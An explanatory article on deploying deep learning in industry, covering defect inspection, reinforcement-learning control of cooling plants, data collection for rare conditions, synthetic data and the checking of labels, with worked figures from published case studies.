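# Deep Learning in Industrial Use: Training Data, Reward Design and Failures After Deployment

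## From a trained model to a working system

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses neural networks, which are programs that pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, adjusts the numbers in that arithmetic, often millions of them, until the outputs fit a body of data. Companies use these networks to inspect parts, run cooling plants, read medical scans, drive cars, rank products and write text. In all of these fields, engineers have seen networks that did well in development do worse once people depended on them. This happens partly because of how networks learn and partly because of everything that surrounds them in use.

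### Supervised learning: a camera that finds defective parts

In supervised learning, a network learns from examples labeled with the answers it should reproduce. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes an inspection station at Bosch in India that uses two networks to check the needles of car fuel injectors. The simpler network takes a photograph of the needle's shaft and outputs a probability that the needle is bent or misaligned. Its data consisted of 7,933 photographs, each of a different needle. Of these, 7,479 were labeled "Rotation OK" and 454 were labeled "Rotation Bad".

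Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a photograph *x* with the label *y*, the loss here has the form

loss = −*w*(*y*) · log *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0. The weight *w*(*y*) is larger for the rarer label, so that a mistake on a bad shaft costs about sixteen times as much as the same mistake on a good one. The training procedure computes the loss on a batch of 64 photographs, works out which small change to each adjustable number would lower it, makes those changes, and goes on to the next batch. Krishnaraj and Chopade started from a network that already recognised everyday objects and retrained only its last layers.

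A low loss on the training photographs proves little, because a large network can simply memorise them. The Bosch team therefore trained on 6,346 photographs and kept the rest back. After each pass through the training data they scored the network on a validation set of 792 photographs, and they kept the version that scored best. That choice makes the validation score flattering, so the final score came from a held-out test set of 795 photographs that played no part in training or selection. The network got 99.62% of them right. (A program that answered "OK" every time would have got 94% right, so the accuracy figure impresses less than it seems to. It is more informative that the network caught all 46 bad shafts at the price of three false alarms.)

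Scoring a model on stored data in this way is an offline evaluation. It predicts performance in use only as long as the new needles, lamps and cameras resemble the old ones. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it receives in use. A new lamp on the production line can cause it, as can a different make of scanner in medicine. A test set drawn at random from the same collection as the training set cannot reveal such a shift.

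### Reinforcement learning: a controller that cools a building

Reinforcement learning can be used for tasks where nobody knows the right answer but the result can be scored. For example, nobody knows the ideal settings for a building's cooling plant on a humid afternoon, but the owner can read the electricity meter afterwards. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) applied the method to the plants that chill water for air conditioning at a university and at a large commercial building.

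Every five minutes their controller receives a description of the plant, the state: 50 numbers such as temperatures, water flow and which machines are running. It answers with an action, a set of 12 target values and on/off switches. The rule that leads from state to action is the policy. After each step comes a reward *r*, here the energy used in those five minutes with a minus sign in front. The aim is a policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of rewards over time:

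return = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … = Σ *γᵗrₜ*

The discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With *γ* = 0.99 and five-minute steps, energy saved an hour from now counts for 89% of its value, and energy saved a day from now counts for 6%. Later rewards matter because a setting that saves power immediately can use more power later. Luo and colleagues left out discounting and averaged energy use over a fixed future period, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand.

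A group of networks learns from records of past operation to predict how much energy the plant will use after a given action in a given state. This is supervised learning, with meter readings as labels. At each step, the controller generates 100,000 possible actions and discards those it predicts will break an operating limit. It usually takes the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. Occasionally it tries an action whose effect is less certain, to learn from the result. The networks retrain every day with the new data added.

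The limits are necessary because a policy that only maximised this reward would switch the cooling off. Energy use is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, and the occupants' comfort has to be accounted for separately. Rewards also differ from the camera's labels, which give the right answer. A reward only scores the action taken and doesn't show whether another would have done better, so the controller's own choices determine what data it gets. This difference matters throughout reinforcement learning.

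### The system around the model

The second network at the Bosch station scored poorly on its test, but the system it belongs to works well. The network marks small flaws on the needle's seat, where the injector seals. On the test photographs, it found only 37% of the flaws that people had marked, and only 53% of its marks matched a real flaw. But the station photographs each needle from 18 angles, so a flaw lost in a reflection may show up in the next picture. The system then applies ten fixed rules, which the team took from existing quality standards, to determine which marks count. For instance, the rules allow one small mark on the sealing line but not two.

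Krishnaraj and Chopade tested the station on 380 needles that they had not used to develop either network. When any mark led to rejection, the station caught all 104 defective needles but also rejected 57.6% of the 276 good ones. With the rules in place, it still caught all 104 and rejected 10.9% of the good ones. The networks' outputs were identical in both runs. However, with only 104 defective needles tested, the true miss rate could still be about 3%, and the station still rejects about one good needle in nine.

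*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes the system around a defect detector at a cooker-hood factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over each hood, a server runs the detector, and an operator sees the results on a screen. Ceiling lamps caused reflections on the glass and metal, and on white hoods the detector mistook the lit icons of the control panel for defects. The robot could not reach some parts of the product. Two robots broadcast messages under the same names, and neither ran reliably until the team separated them. Operators had to start each program by hand in the right order until the team added a single button to run the whole sequence.

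The detector reached about 85% accuracy, which Ünal and colleagues accepted because the operator checks every region it flags. That check catches false alarms but protects less well against missed defects, because operators looked at the product 82% less often once the system was running. Inspection quality therefore depends on how operators behave as well as on the model.

### The steps of deployment

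Deployment is the work of turning a model into a product or service that its intended users can rely on. Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022), in *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, adopt an order of steps from earlier work by Ashmore and colleagues:

| Stage | Step | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Collection | Finding out what data exist and where |
| | Preprocessing | Cleaning records and joining sources |
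| | Augmentation | Supplying what the data lack, above all labels |
| | Analysis | Looking for biases, gaps and errors |
| Model learning | Model selection | Choosing a type and size of model |
| | Training | Fitting the model to the data |
| | Hyper-parameter selection | Choosing settings that training leaves fixed, such as the number of layers |
| Model verification | Requirement encoding | Turning the needs of the business into measures |
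| | Formal verification | Showing that the model meets a specification or regulation |
| | Test-based verification | Trying the model on new data, in simulation or in the field |
| Model deployment | Integration | Building the software that runs the model |
| | Monitoring | Watching inputs, outputs and performance |
| | Updating | Retraining and replacing the model |

In practice the stages overlap, and a discovery late in the process often sends a team back to the data.

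Paleyes and colleagues reviewed published accounts of single deployments, reviews of particular industries and "lessons learned" papers, most of them from the preceding five years, and found reported difficulties at every step. Before Atlanta's fire department could predict which buildings most needed inspection, its developers had to join 12 datasets in which the same addresses were written differently. Airbnb first tried a complex network for its search ranking, failed several times to deploy it, and got a working system only after reducing it to a single hidden layer of 32 units. Booking.com found across 150 models that a better model often brought no gain for the business, partly because extra clicks did not become bookings. One team tested a learning radio controller at length in an emulator on the ground, but conditions on the International Space Station were so harsh that the team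 could run only some of its planned experiments. Developers of a warning system for two American police departments had to build all their monitoring from scratch, even though their monitoring needs were quite ordinary. People who have learned when to trust a model may do worse with a more accurate successor that makes different mistakes.

The survey shows that problems occur at each step, but not how often, because Paleyes and colleagues looked for problems step by step, conducted no interviews and declined to rank what they found. Still, the range of cases is a useful corrective to the research literature, most of which focuses on model learning.

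### What practitioners complain about

Interviews and surveys give some idea of how often teams run into difficulties. *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (Nahar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) combines 50 such studies, covering more than 4,758 practitioners, and sorts 520 passages about difficulties into groups. In 19 of the studies, practitioners complained that models are hard to test because no specification fixes how many mistakes, and of what kind, are acceptable. The same number of studies report a lack of suitable tools and infrastructure. Three problems each appear in 17 studies: poor data quality, business goals too vague to translate into a measure for the model, and customers or managers who expect the impossible, such as a detector with no false alarms. In 15 studies, teams gave serious thought to monitoring only after launch.

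Vague goals and inflated expectations harm projects before anyone has collected data, in a phase that Paleyes and colleagues left out of their scheme. On this evidence, a list of deployment steps should start earlier than theirs.

The counts need careful interpretation because the 50 studies asked different questions, and a problem may exist even where a study does not mention it. Only five report that testing and monitoring a model in live use is difficult or neglected, which could mean that few teams struggle with it or that few have reached that stage. Nahar and colleagues give much the same two explanations for why there are few complaints about the quality of whole systems. They also excluded difficulties that arise only in a data scientist's modelling work, so the totals favour engineering and organisational problems.

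Newer studies suggest that the pattern has persisted despite a change of technology. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, systems in which a language model uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners behind 86 deployed or pilot systems. Reliability was the main difficulty, and 74% of the systems relied mainly on people to evaluate the output. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), builders of software-engineering agents also complained of unreliable evaluation signals, and of instability when the underlying model changes. For machine learning in general, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) lists the two most frequently reported challenges as tracing a fault to the component that caused it and gaps in skills and organisation.

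### How far to trust case studies

Much of what outsiders know about deployment comes from the companies themselves. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) write that scientists in technology firms generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Their example is a Facebook paper on a measure that appeared to reduce hate speech. They know of no Facebook publication about a measure that failed, so a reader cannot tell whether this was the first measure tried or the first that worked. They are writing about the social harm of technology products, which companies have more reason to conceal than problems in factory inspection, but engineering reports go through the same selection. Paleyes and colleagues write that what practitioners learn in industry often "goes unpublished", and Ünal and colleagues say that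 installation problems usually stay in internal reports. Interviews are also affected, because most of the people who agree to talk built the systems they describe.

Academic publishing also filters which results appear. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined research that uses machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 93% of the 82 articles they reviewed claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline.

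Even a candid report may not show what caused the result. At the cooker-hood factory, the team added lamps, moved them, fitted an anti-glare lens and retrained the detector on new pictures, then reported one accuracy figure for all the changes combined. Inspection time fell from 82 to 61 seconds per unit, but the robots, the detector and a new division of labour were all introduced together. The Bosch comparison is more informative about causes because it held the networks' outputs fixed and changed only the rules. Luo and colleagues made a fair comparison by alternating the new and old controllers daily, a form of A/B test, and measured energy savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites.

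Such live comparisons are scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) found few field applications of reinforcement learning outside games, robotics and language models, and fewer still that were adequately documented. Gains against a live control were mostly between a fraction of a percent and a few percent, while gains in simulations and replays of historical data ranged from tens of percent to more than a hundred. The two ranges come from different projects, so the gap does not measure how much any one simulation overstated its gains. Some live gains were larger, including those in the cooling trial and in an Alibaba advertising system that raised purchases per unit of cost by 13% in a live test with a thousand advertisers. Nearly all the confirmed deployments come from a handful of very large technology firms. These firms make enough decisions to measure a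 gain of half a percent, and their existing systems are already tuned well enough to leave little room for a larger one. A factory with an older controller might gain more but would find the gain harder to prove.

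## Collecting data that covers the conditions of use

Data collection is the first step in the sequence that Paleyes and colleagues adopt. Situations missing from the collected data are hard to notice later, because they are usually missing from the test set too. A team therefore has to decide beforehand which situations the data must contain, and then check that it contains them.

### Listing the conditions and estimating how often they occur

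Data collection usually starts with a list of whatever varies in use and could change the input or the right answer. For a camera on a production line, that means product variants, lighting, dirt on the lens and each kind of defect. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe such a list for Waymo, a driverless taxi company, whose driving logs they sorted into 11 categories. Nine cover particular kinds of situation, such as construction zones, cyclists, or animals and furniture on the road. The tenth holds difficult scenes that people picked by hand, and the eleventh holds whatever fits nowhere else. Any list needs categories like these last two, because nobody can think of every situation in advance.

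The next step is to estimate how often each condition occurs. If a situation appears in a fraction *p* of all frames (single images from a video), then *n* randomly chosen frames contain it on average

expected examples = *n* × *p*

times. A situation found in 1 of 100,000 frames appears about 10 times in a million. A team that wants 1,000 examples would need 100 million frames, and at ten seconds a frame it would take one person about 140 working years to look through them. Small collections can easily miss the situation altogether. The chance of finding no example is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e*^(−*np*), which comes to 37% for 100,000 frames. It takes about 300,000 frames to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

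These formulas assume that each frame is an independent draw, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. The cameras used for Xu and colleagues' data record ten images a second, so ten examples of a rare situation could all come from the same second of driving. Counting separate encounters is safer than counting frames.

Teams search for situations that random sampling misses. Xu and colleagues combined hand-written rules with a language model that can interpret images. The rules used labels that other models had already attached to the logs, such as the positions and paths of nearby vehicles. From one set of 6,391,012 miles, this automatic search selected 6,888 miles, so human reviewers had to check only about 0.1% of the distance. They kept about 30% of those miles, or 0.03% of the original distance.

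The 30% figure measures how many of the selected miles were unusual, but not how many unusual miles the search missed. Counting the misses would take a lot of work. If the search missed as many unusual miles as it found, a reviewer would expect to find only one in about every 3,000 rejected miles. The misses are also unlikely to be random, because the rules can only select what somebody thought to describe and the existing models detected.

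Searching deliberately for rare events also distorts how often they appear in a dataset. For the driving dataset in *nuReasoning* (2026), researchers used an automatic evaluator to score more than 100,000 half-minute clips for rarity and risk, and experts accepted 82% of the clips it selected. The researchers caution that the finished dataset does not reflect how often events occur in routine driving. A team therefore needs a random sample to estimate how often events occur, as well as the searched collection to provide enough rare cases for training.

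### Data cascades

A team that knows what data it needs can still end up with different data. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports on interviews with 53 practitioners between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West African countries, mostly Nigeria. All were applying machine learning where mistakes can hurt people or other living things, especially in health and farming. The paper defines a data cascade as a data problem that compounds through later stages and does damage downstream. At least one cascade was reported by 92% of the practitioners, and 45.3% reported two or more in a single project.

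| Cause | Share reporting it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The physical world differs from the training data or changes | 54.7% | Weather moved traffic cameras, and the system failed to detect violations |
| Developers lack knowledge of the field | 43.4% | Wildlife patrollers disputed a model's predicted poaching sites, and the developers learned that their data left out most attacks |
| The people who collect the data have other priorities | 32.1% | Field workers forgot to reset a GPS app, which logged positions every hour instead of every five minutes |
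| Organisations do not document the data they share | 20.8% | Collaborators changed the format of medical robotics data, and the project lost four months of it |

Cascades caused by physical-world conditions took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after release. They typically began with training data that was too clean. For example, developers of eye-disease detectors trained their models on spotless images to get high scores, and the models then failed on images with small specks of dust. A few teams avoided this by adding noisy images to the training set.

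The other causes have more to do with how projects treat the people who collect data. About three quarters of the practitioners had to build datasets from scratch, often with nurses, farmers or patrollers who recorded the data on top of their normal jobs. One health worker in India stopped making an effort because the pay was 3,000 rupees a month whether the data was good or bad. Conflicting priorities came up in 57.1% of the African interviews and 12.5% of the American ones. American developers could more often start from satellite images or public datasets. Some remedies were simple. One project showed its data collectors the quality of their recordings as they worked, and they became more careful. Another project saved most of an expensive ocean dataset because someone had noted the time of a lunch break.

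The 92% is only the share of interviewees who recalled such a problem, and the problems ranged from wasted effort to harm. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and chose fields where data is scarce, so the figure can't be generalized to factory inspection or online services. The two-to-three-year delay is arguably the more useful finding, because a trial of a few months would miss a fault that takes that long to appear.

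### Gaps that more data does not fill

In *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson, 2026), 16 practitioners from nine organisations, interviewed between April and June 2026, describe similar problems in newer systems. One participant, who managed a product that analyses vehicle fleet data, had access to records of 10,000 crashes. The most violent crashes destroy the recorder inside the vehicle, so they never entered the data. The participant estimated that this missing tenth of crashes accounted for 95% of the fatal accidents.

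The arithmetic of rare cases needs another factor here, the probability *c* that an event leaves a record:

expected examples = *n* × *p* × *c*

When *c* is zero, driving more miles adds none of the missing cases, so they have to come from another source, such as police reports, crash tests or a recorder that transmits its data before it breaks. Someone had to ask how a crash gets into the database to find the problem, because no statistic computed from the 10,000 records would have revealed it.

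Another participant described a driving model that developed a directional bias because some regions were over-represented in its training data. Having some examples of everything would not have prevented this, because the problem was their proportions. The bias was also hard to trace. Older driving software has separate parts for recognising objects, predicting their movement and planning a path, and engineers can inspect what passes between them. This model was a single network that turned camera images into driving actions, without those intermediate results, so the engineers had to find causes by experiment.

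Faults are even harder to trace when responsibility is divided. Participants told Gopinath and colleagues that different teams own the data source, the model and the checks, and that nobody owns the whole chain. A defect can then pass through several stages that each look correct. The researchers suggest making someone responsible for the path from data collection to the system's decisions, but they have not tested whether this helps.

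The sample is small, and nine of the 16 participants worked on cars and other safety-critical systems. The researchers recruited through professional networks and referrals, and one of them coded all the transcripts. The interviews cannot be used to estimate how common any of these problems are. The destroyed recorders are still a useful case, because the same reasoning applies to any sensor that fails in the conditions it is meant to record.

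Many problems with data have published solutions, but companies often don't use them. In *Data management for production quality deep learning models*, Munappy, Bosch and colleagues (2022) identified 20 difficulties in six industrial deep learning systems, gathered solutions from 48 articles and took them back to practitioners. Many of the solutions were too expensive, needed skills or equipment the companies lacked, solved only part of the problem or did not suit the application.

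### Collecting from failures in use

Since no list of conditions is complete, teams also use failures in service to decide what to collect next. Peter Gao describes his work at the self-driving car start-up Cruise in The Gradient's *Lessons From Deploying Deep Learning To Production* (2022). Within a few weeks, the team trained its first model, an open-source network, on public data and put it on the car. Testers soon noticed errors, but the engineers were busy and looked into them only three months later. By then, changes elsewhere in the code had broken the training and validation scripts. After repairing the scripts, the engineers concluded that they needed new data from Cruise's own vehicles to fix many of the errors. They took another three months to set up labeling and release a model trained on randomly chosen images from the cars.

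Training on random images fixed the easy problems, and then progress slowed. The model did badly in rain, which is rare in San Francisco, and on green traffic cones, which are much rarer than orange ones. In each case the team collected and labeled more images of the difficult condition and retrained the model, and performance improved. This became a routine in which the team found failures, worked out what they had in common, collected and labeled similar cases, retrained the model, checked it and released it. As the tools improved, the team completed this cycle every month and eventually every week.

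The loop depends on noticing failures. Customers and operators report some of them. Software can find others by comparing two detectors, one using camera images and one using lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light), and flagging objects they disagree on. Engineers can also look at inputs where the model had low confidence, or at training examples with unusually high loss, some of which are mislabeled. All of these methods miss some failures. For example, two detectors can overlook the same object, and a network can be confident and wrong.

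Gao estimates that careful selection of difficult or rare data solved around 90% of the problems, and changes to the model solved the rest. The estimate is from memory, without published measurements, and Gao later founded a company that sells tools for improving datasets. *The Grind for Good Data* (Cha, Oh and colleagues, 2022) supports the general pattern. It draws on interviews with 19 practitioners, three of whom described building datasets to detect product defects. No two followed the same procedure, but they agreed that repeatedly rebuilding the data is normal and that people have to inspect it by hand.

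Waymo now runs a largely automated version of the loop. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), a model called the Critic searches the driving logs for poor behaviour. The company then generates better alternatives for those moments, trains on them and tests the result in simulation before release. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) also describes automatic labelling and reports from riders and local people. The reports matter because the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all derive from the same model and could share its blind spots.

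Simulation lets Waymo rehearse some rare events before they happen on the road, where the first example may be an accident. But Waymo holds that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace experience of driving without a human driver. The company has an interest in saying so, since it has far more of that experience than most competitors. Still, the claim is consistent with the problem of unlisted conditions, because a simulator contains only the kinds of events that came from its designers or its training data.

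### When synthetic data helps

Synthetic data is generated by a program rather than recorded by a sensor. *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception* (Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann, 2026) compares three ways to make synthetic images. Rendering uses a three-dimensional model of the object. The program places every scratch itself, so the labels are exact, but the images contain only the variation that somebody programmed. Physical simulation starts from a real image and applies a formula for some process, such as dye bleeding in an early colour photograph. Its labels are also exact, but it reproduces only the effects that the formula describes. An image generator adapted to a small set of real photographs captures the look of the real camera and surface, but it does not output the defect's exact location, so the labels are approximate.

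In *SynSur*, Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues (2026) tested an image generator on pits in steel spindles and scratches on phone screens. They adapted it using 100 real examples of each defect, then had it add defects to photographs of undamaged parts. For the pits, they made 1,000 images and kept the best 420, which took about eight hours on one graphics processor. They then trained several detectors on different mixtures of real and generated images and measured their average precision on real photographs. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more of the defects, locates them accurately and raises few false alarms.

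| Detector and defect | All real | Half real, half synthetic | All synthetic | All real plus as many synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv26, pits | 0.652 | 0.641 | 0.393 | 0.667 |
| LW-DETR, pits | 0.666 | 0.642 | 0.456 | 0.661 |
| YOLOX, pits | 0.595 | 0.568 | 0.294 | 0.606 |
| YOLOv26, scratches | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.500 | 0.910 |

Synthetic images alone produced poor detectors in every case. Replacing half of the real images with synthetic ones reduced performance only slightly, which is useful when experts have to label every defect. This may save less labeling than it seems to, because the generator had learned from labeled defects in the training set. Adding synthetic images to the full real set brought at most a small gain. The last column shows the better of two training lengths. With the same number of passes through the data as the all-real run, YOLOv26 gained only 0.007 on the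 pits, less than the variation between repeated runs. On the scratches, where real photographs were already sufficient, adding synthetic images made the results worse. The labels may have contributed, because the software that outlined the synthetic pits failed on thin scratches and the team used oversized outlines instead.

Adding synthetic images helps much more when real data is scarce. Sinha and colleagues trained detectors on real and rendered images of scratches on a glossy toy car. Detectors trained on a small fraction of the real images failed, but adding rendered images to only 10% of the real ones kept performance high. Rendered images combined with half of the real ones worked better than the full real set alone. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) reports a similar result for detecting pallets. Synthetic images alone were not good enough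 for the real application, but adding them to a tenth of the real data clearly helped, including on test images from outside the original conditions. In *Data-Centric Visual Development for Self-Driving Labs* (2025), accuracy at spotting air bubbles in automated laboratory equipment stayed above 99% with up to three quarters synthetic images and dropped markedly when all of them were synthetic.

No single ratio of synthetic to real training images works for every task. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) found that, across 13 object detectors, one synthetic image for every two real ones worked best, and equal numbers were worse. In *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026), the best mixture had seven synthetic images for each real one. It reduced the counting error by 7.6%, and the benefit disappeared beyond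 about 22 to one. The error also fell further when branch counts in the synthetic images nearly matched those of real plants than when the researchers spread the counts evenly.

Synthetic data is least dependable for cases that nobody has recorded. A participant in the interviews by Gopinath and colleagues explained that examples generated from a few real ones cluster around them. If the real examples cover only a small part of what can occur, the synthetic ones cover the same part, and the larger dataset still doesn't show where one class ends and the next begins. Unusual objects also remained a weak point on the rural roads. Rendering and simulation can go beyond the recorded examples when engineers know what to model, and another participant used artificial scenarios for that purpose. Synthetic data can also be more accurate than real data. One participant trusted computed distances in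 artificial scenes more than distances measured outdoors, because the outdoor measurements were unreliable.

Experiments with text also favour mixtures. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1,000 language models trained on ordinary web pages, pages rephrased by another model, machine-written textbooks, or combinations of these. With large amounts of training text, models trained on one third rephrased pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web pages alone. Using only rephrased pages did not speed up training, and using only textbooks gave clearly worse results on many kinds of text. The largest models had three billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and the paper's projections suggest that larger models tolerate a high share of synthetic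 text less well.

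## Labels: what they stand for and how to check them

A network can learn the wrong thing even when its training data covers every condition of use, because it learns to predict the labels it is given. Some labels measure something other than what people care about. Others measure the right thing but contain mistakes, and if the test set contains the same mistakes, they will not show up in the test score.

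### Choosing what the label stands for

Many American health systems use software to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, and the health system spends less on Black patients because they have less access to care. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

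Better prediction would not have helped, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the health system spends $80 on a Black patient for every $100 it spends on an equally ill White patient. A program that predicts cost perfectly will score the Black patient 20% lower, so that patient will reach the same cutoff only if they need 25% more care. Any method that fits its labels well, whether or not it is a deep network, will reproduce this gap, and a more powerful method will reproduce it more exactly.

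Testing did not reveal the problem either, because cost looked like a good proxy for health by some measures of accuracy. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness, separately for each group. Other teams can check their own proxies by measuring the real goal directly in a sample of cases. For example, a factory that uses warranty claims to label defects could inspect parts sold in countries where customers rarely make claims.

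### Small error rates and rare defects

Even a label that stands for the right thing can be unreliable when that thing is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 parts are defective, and the people labeling them miss 10% of the defective parts and label 1% of the good parts defective. They give that label to 90 defective parts and 99 good ones, so fewer than half of the 189 parts labeled defective are correctly labeled.

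These labels also distort test scores. A perfect model would appear to miss 99 of the 189 "defects", and a model that copied every labeling mistake would score 100%.

If three people label each part and the majority decides, about 100 parts end up marked, and 97 of them are defective. The number of wrong labels falls from 109 to about six. These figures hold only if the three people make unrelated mistakes. If a reflection looks like a scratch to all of them, voting will not remove the error.

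### Written guidelines

Voting also works poorly when people follow different rules. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) examines a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. The collection is the standard test for software that sorts documents by type. Each page has one of 16 labels, such as letter, memo, budget or invoice, but the researchers who released the collection in 2015 didn't publish definitions of the labels. Nobody documented who assigned them, but it was probably library staff.

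Larson and Leach wrote the missing guidelines after reading 1,000 pages from each category. Cheques, for example, appeared under both budget and invoice, so the new rules put them under budget, where they were more common. Seven student volunteers then checked all 400,000 pages over about two years, and the project leader reviewed every page they rejected or were unsure about. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong. About half of the mislabeled pages fitted no category, and the rest belonged in a different category or fitted several. The error rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters, many of which were memos. Because the rules were written after the pages were labeled, some of the labels counted as wrong are borderline cases that the original labelers may have had reasons to decide differently.

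Guidelines usually need revision once labeling begins. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, which researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. They first asked annotators to label every visible object, but the answers depended on how closely each person looked. They changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. Other questions came up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. Each change left earlier labels out of date, so the team is now going through the images a second time.

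### Measuring agreement

To find out whether people apply the guidelines in the same way, a team can have two of them label the same examples independently. If two labelers from the parts example make unrelated mistakes, their results look like this on average:

| | B marks defective | B marks good |
|---|---|---|
| A marks defective | 82 | 107 |
| A marks good | 107 | 9,704 |

They agree on 97.9% of the parts, which sounds excellent. But each of them marks only 1.89% of the parts, so they would agree on 96.3% even if they placed their marks at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

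κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*) = (0.9786 − 0.9629) / (1 − 0.9629) ≈ 0.42

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance, 0.0189² + 0.9811². A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is low here because A and B agree on only 82 of the 296 parts that at least one of them marked.

Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two people. Larson and Leach's team reached 0.74, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement, on 1,500 pages from five categories. For ordered grades, weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. All of these measure only consistency, so people who share a misunderstanding can still score highly.

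### How eye specialists disagreed

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause vision loss. Doctors grade it from photographs of the back of the eye on a five-step scale: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues at Google published a network that detects cases needing referral, the kind of system that clinics in India and Thailand later tried. Eye doctors graded the images independently, and the majority grade became the reference for testing.

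In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues checked how reliable such majority grades are. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication. Of the 1,813 photographs clear enough to grade, the consensus put 210 at moderate or worse disease. Working alone, the specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of these, and the majority of their separate grades caught 88%. The majority grade missed 25 cases, 22 of which it had recorded as no disease. It raised false alarms on under 1% of the photographs that the consensus put below moderate.

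Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs, and their majority decision caught 84%. A retina specialist then reviewed the 193 cases where that decision differed from the consensus. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels and an early sign of the disease. Another 20% involved dust specks or lens marks that resemble disease. These can appear in the same place in every photograph from a camera, so a person who misreads one may repeat the mistake many times, and a network can learn it.

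The discussions also revealed that some specialists had been judging swelling at the centre of the retina by deposits within twice the distance that the protocol specified. The team had to exclude the specialists' separate grades for that condition from its analysis.

Adjudicating all 1.7 million training photographs would have been far too expensive. Krause and colleagues instead adjudicated a separate set of 3,737, equal to 0.22% of the training set, and used them to choose settings such as image size. They measured each model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen diseased photograph a higher score than a randomly chosen one without the disease. For moderate or worse disease, the results were:

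| Model | AUC with majority labels | AUC with adjudicated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| 2016 model with larger images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| New model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The new model also had more training data and a different design, and it combined ten networks, so the rise from 0.942 to 0.986 does not measure the benefit of adjudication. The effect of better labels is easier to see in the choice of image size for detecting mild disease. Larger images raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when judged by adjudicated labels, but by less than 0.01 when judged by majority labels. A microaneurysm may fill a single pixel or less in the smaller images, and the majority labels often missed microaneurysms too. A team relying on the majority labels could have concluded that larger images gave little benefit.

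The consensus is still the judgement of three people looking at a photograph, and a different panel might have set different boundaries. But the study gives good reason to spend the budget for expert labels on the examples used to guide decisions and measure performance, and to accept cheaper labels for most of the training data.

### Using a model to find wrong labels

When people cannot check every label, they can use a model to choose which ones to check. The simplest method is to start with the examples that have the highest loss. The team divides the data into, say, five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to predict the labels of the fifth. It repeats this for each part, so that every prediction comes from a model that did not train on that example and so cannot have memorised its label. If rare labels get no extra weight, a recorded label to which the model gives a probability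 of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) tested a closely related method on ImageNet, ranking images by the average probability that 66 classifiers gave to the recorded label. Among the lowest-ranked 3.8% of images, 58% had wrong labels, compared with 11.1% of all images. Checking those images therefore finds about five times as many wrong labels as checking the same number at random, but they contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels.

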